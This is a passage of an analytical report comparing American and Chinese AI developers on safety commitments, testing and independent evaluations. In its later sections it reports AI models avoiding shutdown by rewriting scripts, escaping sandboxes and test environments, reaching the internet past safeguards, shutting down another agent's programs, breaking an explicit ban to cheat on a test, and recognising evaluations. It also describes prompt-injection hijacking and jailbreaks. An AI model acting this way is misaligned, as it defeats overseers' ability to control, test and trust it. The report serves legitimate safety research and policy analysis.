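This does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation according to people who think the closeness of the race matters most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The first commitment closely resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a developer can be only as careful as its lead allows.

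### How a competitor's carelessness spreads

OpenAI's clause for the same problem lets it lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the company's shorter public version, which said that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements".

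Google DeepMind takes competitors into account when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If similar models with few protections are already public, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Meta's thresholds, in the text METR quotes, depend on what a model would "uniquely enable" someone to do. This could have a similar effect, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack that people can already carry out with a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in some of their weapons thresholds by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021 or the AI of 2023, so later releases don't change the baseline.

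Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is very good at hacking, and users quickly strip out its safeguards. OpenAI could confirm this by downloading the model. It could then relax its own safeguards against hacking to a level just above the Chinese company's, provided it judged that overall risk would hardly rise. Google DeepMind could treat the release as a reason to accept more risk from its next model. Neither company would have broken its framework, but American practice would have moved towards Chinese practice. A careless American competitor could have the same effect, since the clauses apply to any developer and xAI promises little.

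This reasoning is fairly sound for misuse, because refusing to help an attacker achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere for free. It is much weaker for misalignment, because one company's failure to control its AI doesn't make a second uncontrolled AI harmless, and the second may be the one that succeeds in taking over. Google DeepMind partly recognizes this difference. It considers competitors' models when judging misuse, but not when judging whether its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. By contrast, OpenAI's clause covers self-improving AI as well as weapons and hacking, and Anthropic's commitments cover every kind of catastrophic risk.

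In the earlier example, the American winner had a 60 percent chance of doing the extra safety work and the Chinese winner had a 30 percent chance, so the takeover risks were 66 percent and 78 percent. If competitor clauses reduce the American chance to 45 percent, the American takeover risk rises to 72 percent. The extra risk from a Chinese victory then falls from 12 percentage points to 6, but only because an American victory has become more dangerous.

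The two companies also treat missing evidence differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can prove that a competitor is careless. Anthropic's second commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so it doesn't apply if there is no such evidence for even one of them. If a Chinese developer reached that level and published nothing about its safety measures, this commitment would not require Anthropic to delay, even if the developer was in fact very careful. Convincing evidence of safety from Chinese developers could therefore make an American company more careful too.

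| Developer | Joint commitments signed | Own framework | Promise to stop or delay development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | Yes | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close competitors are demonstrably safe |
| OpenAI | Seoul | Yes | Halt at a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it may lower if a competitor is careless |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | Yes | Continue only with adequate security for the model's parameters |
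| Meta | Seoul | Yes | Stop if it cannot reduce a critical risk (2025 text; since weakened) |
| xAI | Seoul | Yes | None as of December 2025 |
| Z.ai | Seoul; Chinese pledge of 2024 | None published | None published beyond Seoul |
| Alibaba | Chinese pledge of 2024 | None published | None published |
| DeepSeek | Chinese pledge of 2024 | None published | None published |

### What a promise is worth as evidence

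The best test so far of an American developer's threshold came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after another of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical rating and reports that one large training run did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

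The threshold clearly influenced what OpenAI did, but it is less clear that OpenAI did everything it had promised. The framework called for a halt to further development, and the company continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. At that point, OpenAI was both judging whether it had met a rule it had written itself and revising that rule.

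In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment protections that the company's framework required for a model so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and thought the extra measures applied only to models with more autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. Calvin's reading is more natural, because the framework lists these protections as a requirement for large-scale internal use of such models and mentions long-range autonomy only in its description of the danger.

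Anthropic has published a list of its lapses under the first version of its policy. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late and didn't use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in others. These failures are small, and the company deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Its policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

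Written promises have not been a good guide to which company would slow down. In August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic, which had dropped its commitment to pause, later delayed pretraining its next model from November to January.

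The Chinese record is shorter and harder to judge. Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments clearly broke them by failing to publish frameworks. Their domestic pledges are too general for an outsider to tell when a company has broken them. American companies have more known and alleged violations partly because they made more specific promises, so the difference in counts does not show that Chinese companies keep their word better.

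A published framework also does not prove that a company is careful. METR notes that Californian law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, so a careless company will usually have one too. Suppose, for illustration, that any developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 95 percent of careful American developers and 70 percent of careless ones publish a framework, seeing one raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to 58 percent. If only 30 percent of careful Chinese developers publish one, because nobody expects them to, and 5 percent of careless ones do, the absence of a framework lowers the chance from 50 to 42 percent. These figures favour the American developers, but by much less than the difference in published frameworks would suggest.

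A promise is better evidence of a company's safety practices when the company keeps it despite some disadvantage to itself. OpenAI's delay of Astra is one example, although it fell short of the full halt in the framework. Chinese companies have not published thresholds that would let outsiders tell when they face the same choice.

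## What developers test and publish before release

A company can test its models carefully without publishing a framework or a threshold, but outsiders learn about the tests only if someone publishes the results. Chinese developers rarely published theirs before the autumn of 2026.

### A count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent. For nine models, or 1.1 percent of the total, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure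 for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with a safety statement but no test result that anyone could match to the model.

The total works out at about 95 models per company in under six years, so most can't be flagships, and many must be small, specialised or slightly altered versions of other models. In November, for example, Tencent released the parameters of three versions of its Hy4 model: the standard model, a compressed version and the base model from before the final stages of training. If a company tests only the main model and publishes the result, a count of releases could show one documented model and two undocumented ones. The count also starts two years before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4, when few developers anywhere published such results.

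China Economic Review notes that companies may also have tested models privately. Chinese developers could therefore have tested anywhere from 3.6 to 100 percent of their models. The share is probably well above the minimum, because Chinese officials inspect models before release and companies will want to know in advance whether their models will pass. But because those inspections mainly concern censorship, much of the private testing probably does too.

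No matching count exists for American developers. They also release many small models, and a count of all of them would probably look worse than the record of the flagship Claude and GPT models. The 3.6 percent figure shows that Chinese companies have published very little, but not how much more American companies publish.

Of the 31 models with a published result, 22 got it only after launch, and that proportion depends much less than the 3.6 percent does on how many minor variants are in the total. Thorbecke is too generous in describing the 3.6 percent as "accompanied by" a safety report, since only 1.1 percent of all models had a result by launch. Delay matters more for open-weight models, because a company that finds a serious problem after release can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

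### How American developers test their flagships

A fairer comparison covers only the best models each country's developers released in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* examined the flagship models available in the first half of the year and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document how they test for dangerous abilities.

A central part of this work is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so the three companies test "helpful-only" versions that are not trained to refuse. They also give models scaffolding, which is software for using tools and working through long tasks. Outside testers also examine some models, and the companies pay bounties to people who find flaws.

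Two panel members thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself and whether it schemes, meaning it pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. These tests are more directly relevant to takeover by a misaligned AI than tests of weapons knowledge.

Some American developers do less. Meta increased its internal and external testing but left out tests of manipulation. xAI published no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and one panel member found "gaping holes" in its assessment.

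The panel also found gaps that even the leading companies share. None had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none has its evaluations independently checked. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish.

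For misaligned AI, the most serious gap in testing is the period before release, when a model can already do damage. OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and no other company explained how its external tests relate to internal use. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet, so a thorough test just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

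### What changed in China in autumn 2026

Until recently, Chinese developers published much less than this about their flagship models. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that its system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests, though DeepSeek might have run some without publishing the results. As late as August 2026, the table of contents in Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for an early version of Hy4, listed a section on known limitations but none on safety.

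When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to publish the model's parameters within days, along with a system card focused on cybersecurity and biological safety (Tencent, 2026). According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* (2026), Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in training to "defensive" content. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising the Reuters story, adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but still trained Hy4 to find software flaws and help fix them. Tencent's own security specialists then found no sign that the model increased the risk of hacking, and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier.

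Tencent published the system card on 20 November. It covers Tencent's evaluation methods, test results and known risks, according to *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Thorbecke reports that the card is 81 pages long and that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. Tencent described the card as a continuation of its practice of publishing safety evaluations with its models. That seems inconsistent with the August preview, whose model card had no safety section.

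Strictly speaking, Tencent was still late, because Hy4 had been in use for 16 days when the card appeared. A count like SemiAnalysis's might therefore exclude Hy4 from the models with a result at launch. But the card came before the step Tencent could not undo, which was publishing the parameters the same day. Until then, Tencent could still have corrected or withdrawn the model.

The most relevant part of the Hy4 launch for misalignment may be Tencent's use of the model to help build better AI. Tencent says that Hy4 is entering the next stage of this process, called recursive self-improvement, and has already improved the software for training smaller models. American frameworks treat this ability as a danger in its own right once it is strong enough. Limiting a model's hacking data does not address this danger, although a model that is bad at hacking would find it harder to escape.

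DeepSeek instead paid an outside organisation to assess its flagship model. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the Shanghai risk framework, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and how well the model's safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

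These terms compare fairly well with American practice, although the American panel's complaint about developers paying their testers also applies to DeepSeek. There is some reason to believe that Concordia AI was free to publish what it found, because it reported the awkward finding that the model sometimes rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down.

The testers had less access than those in the best American tests. They used only DeepSeek's API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model, and could not look inside the model or observe its training. They ran the tests with and without added guardrails, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the guardrails out. They also checked their records for refusals that could hide an ability, shortcuts, and evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness was common in some of the standard tests for misalignment and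 resistance to shutdown, so Concordia AI advises caution about those results.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 13 August, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Concordia AI published the assessment 15 weeks later, on 26 November. The assessment can help DeepSeek with its next model and warn people who use this one, but it played no part in any published decision about whether V4 Pro was safe to release.

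Three other companies changed how they release models. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM 5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a company time to notice problems before everyone can download the model. Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. These are real precautions that may have lost the companies some customers. But Thorbecke gives no test results, so it is unclear how much ability Moonshot removed or what problem would have made Z.ai stop the release.

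Most of these measures deal with misuse. Only the DeepSeek assessment clearly tested for loss of control, though Tencent's outside evaluations may have too. Still, the changes weaken the claim that Chinese companies won't accept any disadvantage for safety. Five companies that compete for the same customers made them within a few months of each other, so the next Chinese developer to release a flagship model without safety results will stand out more than DeepSeek did in 2025.

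Some people in China blame American policy for the remaining gap. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that several people its researchers met argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less for testing. This is plausible for long tests of agents, which use a lot of computing power. It is a less convincing explanation for unpublished results, because publishing the results of a completed test takes almost no computing power. Chinese companies also have an interest in making the argument, since they want the limits lifted.

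### The tests by CAICT

Outside organizations also test Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has been publishing a safety benchmark since April 2024. *Abandoned?*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, singles it out among Chinese safety benchmarks because it was updated every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle other media, such as images. Its attacks included prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that CAISI also used on GLM-5.2.

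The first version of the benchmark included topics closely related to misaligned AI, such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". This suggests that someone at CAICT wanted to know whether models showed signs of seeking power or turning against people. But ChinAI found that later updates had a narrower scope.

CAICT tested 15 models in a separate round in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Z.ai's GLM series. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two with a worse rating. CAICT has since announced a new round for 2026 and is working with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies.

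The tests found serious risks in some models, but CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. A company whose bad result is anonymised loses no customers over it. Readers can't tell whether the two worst models in a tested group were DeepSeek's only two entries or a pair of small Qwen models that few people use. They also can't check whether a company fixed a problem in its next release, or run the same test on an American model of similar ability and compare the two.

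Anonymity also has some advantages. Companies may be more willing to take part if a poor result won't embarrass them, and CAICT can still tell a developer or a ministry what it found. The tests may therefore make Chinese models safer without giving outsiders much evidence that they are. Safety work that only Chinese officials know about can't reassure an American competitor.

### The *AI Safety Index*

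The most systematic comparison of companies in the two countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, outside tests and news reports. They also sent each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

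Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety organization in Beijing. Each expert graded only some of the areas, giving letter grades against a fixed standard rather than ranking the companies. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0, and averaged them for each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

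| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | D− |
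| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above everyone else. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, and Mistral came last. There were so few graders, with so much discretion, that the difference between scores of 0.88 and 0.87 means nothing, and a different panel could easily reorder the bottom three. But the gap between the top three companies and the three Chinese ones is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

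Risk assessment is the area closest to testing before release. Its six indicators are tests for dangerous abilities, the quality of elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of evaluations, external testing before release, and bounties. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed. xAI got a D− because it had published some tests.

The index is already out of date for China because its June cut-off came before every change that Chinese companies made in the autumn. Neither Tencent nor Moonshot is among its nine companies. When the institute chose the companies, DeepSeek had not yet released its V4 models and had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it on the list. The panel would now have the Concordia AI assessment to grade, but that assessment would not count as external testing before release.

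### Safety or disclosure

Much of the index measures what companies let outsiders see. Safety frameworks and information sharing together make up a third of the overall score, and companies earn credit in these areas mostly by publishing documents, signing commitments or reporting to outside bodies. The information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, whether it reported under a G7 process, and whether it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. Chinese companies have less reason to do the last two, because China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU.

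The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and has to assume that what companies report is true. It also warns that this approach may undervalue important things that are hard to observe, such as a company's safety culture.

The grades for current harms are a partial check on the grades for risk assessment, because they draw partly on benchmarks that outsiders ran on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C− for current harms, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, a difference of less than 0.6 points by the institute's conversion. The gap between the same companies is more than 1.6 points in risk assessment, where the panel depends on what companies publish about their tests. If Z.ai and Alibaba were as careless as their F for risk assessment suggests, their models would probably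 have done worse on current harms.

This check is far from perfect, because the current-harms grades also reflect lawsuits, incidents and military work. American courts and journalists have documented many harms involving American chatbots, while Chinese companies may have had similar incidents that never became public. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests and stays honest, rather than whether it has hidden goals.

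The panel found little of substance in the risk-assessment evidence from Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so their grades reflect missing information more than proven negligence. The panel could examine xAI's tests and found that they omitted important dangers. xAI's D− is therefore better evidence of weak testing than DeepSeek's F, even though it is the higher grade.

Publishing test methods also lets outsiders find mistakes in them and makes it harder for a company to drop a test unnoticed. Companies with embarrassing results have more reason to withhold them, so not publishing should count somewhat against a company, especially now that Tencent has shown that a Chinese company can publish a full system card.

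### Credit for following Chinese law

An index based on American and European expectations could miss safety work that Chinese companies do because the state requires it. To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gave its panel a guide to Chinese regulation for each relevant area, covering binding laws, local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and official guidance. The panel also received summaries of the European code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. There was no formula for using this material, so each expert decided how much credit a company deserved for obeying the law.

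In the previous edition, from December 2025, the experts praised several practices that Chinese law requires. The Future of Life Institute reported that rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, together with voluntary national standards for managing risk, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. The institute was more critical in July 2026, when it said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

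For estimating takeover risk, a test that the law requires is as useful as one that a company chooses to run. It may be more useful, because competitors have to run it too and nobody gains by skipping it. But this depends on the law requiring the right tests. Labeling AI-generated videos doesn't help anyone control a superintelligence, and incident reports help only if the incidents include models that evade supervision. So the panel had good reason not to give Chinese companies much credit for obeying the rules in force in June.

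The same standard should apply to American companies. They published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so some of what looks like leadership may also be compliance with the law.

Voluntary safety work matters most when a company is ahead of everyone else, because regulators are unlikely to have written rules for dangers nobody has encountered yet. According to the Asia Society, Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance issue rather than a research priority.

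## How American and Chinese models behave in independent tests

Whether a company takes safety seriously or treats it as mere compliance does not guarantee how its models will behave. Outsiders can test the models themselves, which is especially easy with the open-weight models that Chinese companies release.

Independent tests measure three things, all of which news reports tend to call safety. Misuse tests measure how hard it is to get harmful help from a model or to turn it against its user. Ability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a company's network. Obedience tests measure whether a model disobeys its instructions or exceeds its limits when nobody is pushing it to.

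Most published comparisons between American and Chinese models test how easily the models can be misused or how capable they are. Only tests of obedience bear directly on misalignment. A model that did whatever anyone told it would fail every misuse test, even if it had no goals of its own.

### Misuse

CAISI used its simulated office to test whether hidden instructions could take over GLM-5.2. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and warns that a hijacked agent could send a user's private data to a stranger or run malicious code.

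The testers collected 31 attacks that anyone can find online. They combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places, and for each of the twelve combinations they picked the attack that worked best on a given model in practice runs, then used it in new scenarios. None of the attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

In a harder version, software designed attacks for each model and improved them with each attempt. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not as long as the closed American models. This version tested only one malicious task and one hiding place, so a broader test might change the order. In September 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than the best American models, but GLM-5.2's result still shows that this weakness is not inherent to Chinese models.

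GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing harmful requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attack code without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

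CAISI ran the American models with their companies' extra filters and the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloaded them would. This is the right setup for estimating how much help a criminal could get, but it is less suitable for judging how well each company trained its model, because the American results reflect the filters as well as the training.

Tests of Z.ai's next model found a wider gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows its own defences well. It is believable that GLM-5.3 did worse, since CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, but the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

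Chinese models also differ a good deal from one another. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max resisted it, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Concordia AI tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That is alarming, but risk can rise because models have become more capable as well as because developers have become less careful. The May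 finding is better evidence of developers' priorities, and it matches the Chinese releases of that autumn, in which most of the new precautions dealt with misuse.

### Ability

CAISI's latest assessments of the three main Chinese open-weight developers, as listed by its parent agency NIST, cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and mostly measure capability. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro only for capability and running costs, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

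*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives details of Moonshot's poor hacking results in July. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, each model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

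GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and was much stronger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes results from an Anthropic test on 100 tasks, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of trials. GLM-5.2 had never succeeded, while Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills had worried governments in April, succeeded in 6 percent. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

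Irregular, an AI security firm, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multistage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the firm's strongest result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. A competitor, an American government centre, a Japanese institute and a private firm have all found the same jump in ability, so national bias is unlikely to explain it.

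For takeover risk, these results mostly show how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned. By that measure, Chinese models are somewhat less dangerous today because they are somewhat weaker, but this would no longer be true if a Chinese developer won the AI race.

### The testers' interests

Governments test AI models for the things that worry them. CAISI describes itself as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". One of its measures, the "CCP alignment score", is the share of Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The score is useful to know about a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the model might escape its developers' control.

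China's government has other priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state-led benchmark officials began building in July 2026 addresses data leaks and hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact.

Both sides also use security findings to compete commercially and politically. In a joint report published in November 2026, two Republican chairmen warned of Chinese models behaving in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect" and recommended building an American alternative (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Introducing its translation of an earlier American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 (2026) told readers that talk of such threats ultimately serves to lobby for suppressing China.

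A tester with an interest in the result can still measure accurately. CAISI reported that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, even though this was good publicity for a Chinese company. Interests probably affect which tests get done more than they affect the results, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has much reason to pay for a careful comparison of misalignment in which its own companies might do worse.

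### Obedience

The broadest test of both countries' models comes from Chinese universities and institutes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, most of whom work at Tsinghua University or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested ten Chinese models and three American ones. They argue that an AI system escapes control only if it has a motive that people did not intend, the ability to act on it, and a way past monitoring. They used 29 tasks to score each model on motive (M), capability (C) and evasion (E), then multiplied the scores:

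Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The motive tasks test for self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, flattering users, and exploring beyond the assigned task. The evasion tasks include tests for deception and sabotage. The formula multiplies the factors, so a low score on any one keeps the total low. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To find out whether the score predicts failures, the researchers tested the models in 400 simulated situations. They counted a failure only if the model carried out a harmful plan and GPT-4.1, acting as a monitor, missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in failure rates between models. The correlation was much lower, at 0.57, for failures in particular situations.

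The results do not divide neatly by country. GPT-5.2 scored low and failed comparatively rarely. Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities but failed more often, largely because it was more inclined to act against monitoring. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did badly, failing 32 percent of the time. One model from each of three American companies is not enough to estimate an American average, especially given the difference between Google's model and OpenAI's.

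Extra training on Qwen's weak points cut its failure rate from 32 to 25 percent, while its average on general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Telling the monitor what to look for reduced failures further, to 22 percent. A gap between two models may therefore reflect how much effort their developers made rather than what they could have achieved.

The total is a poor guide to how a weaker developer's models would behave once they caught up. Suppose one model scores 0.3 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for evasion, and another scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Both sets of scores multiply to 0.12. If only the second model's capability changed, rising to 0.8, its total would double to 0.24. The separate motive and evasion scores are therefore more useful than the total for assessing the risk from a Chinese victory.

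Some of the 400 situations are also closer to misuse than to misalignment. In one, the operator tells the model to keep a hidden copy of attack code that the user has asked it to delete. Alibaba's largest Qwen model did so and concealed what it had done. That is dangerous behaviour, but the model was following an order. Gemini 3 Pro provided a better example of misalignment. When it ran short of memory, it shut down another AI agent's programs to free some, although its instructions had described fights over resources as normal.

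Tsinghua has some interest in the results because one of the models tested, GLM-4.7, comes from Z.ai, which CAISI says was founded by researchers from the university. But a team trying to flatter Chinese developers would be unlikely to use GPT-5.2 as its example of a safer model.

Irregular found a plainer case of disobedience in GLM-5.3. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find, but found that the model often remembered the original code from training and could spot the changes. They told it not to output code from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, but gave no comparable figures for how often they broke an explicit ban. The test therefore shows that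 GLM-5.3 will break a rule to score well, but not whether it does so more often than its American competitors.

The clearest recent figures for American models come from Anthropic's own testing. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tested its models inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

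Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new model was an improvement, although it also had to disclose how badly the old one had behaved. The results include no Chinese model, but they show how much behaviour can vary within one company, since Mythos 5 broke out more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. A comparison of Anthropic with DeepSeek could favour either company, depending on which Claude model the testers used.

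Models from both countries have escaped in settings other than these planned tests. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reposted Wired story, mentions agents that got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and links to a similar case that independent researchers found with Kimi K3. These incidents prove that escapes are possible, but their rate is unknown because nobody knows how many runs passed without one.

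### Models that recognise tests

A low rate of bad behaviour is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Neo Research studied how often models notice that they are being tested, using a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Researchers can then read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the situation as fictional.

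Kimi K2.6 showed evaluation awareness 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80 percent. The rates for Chinese models had been close to zero only months before.

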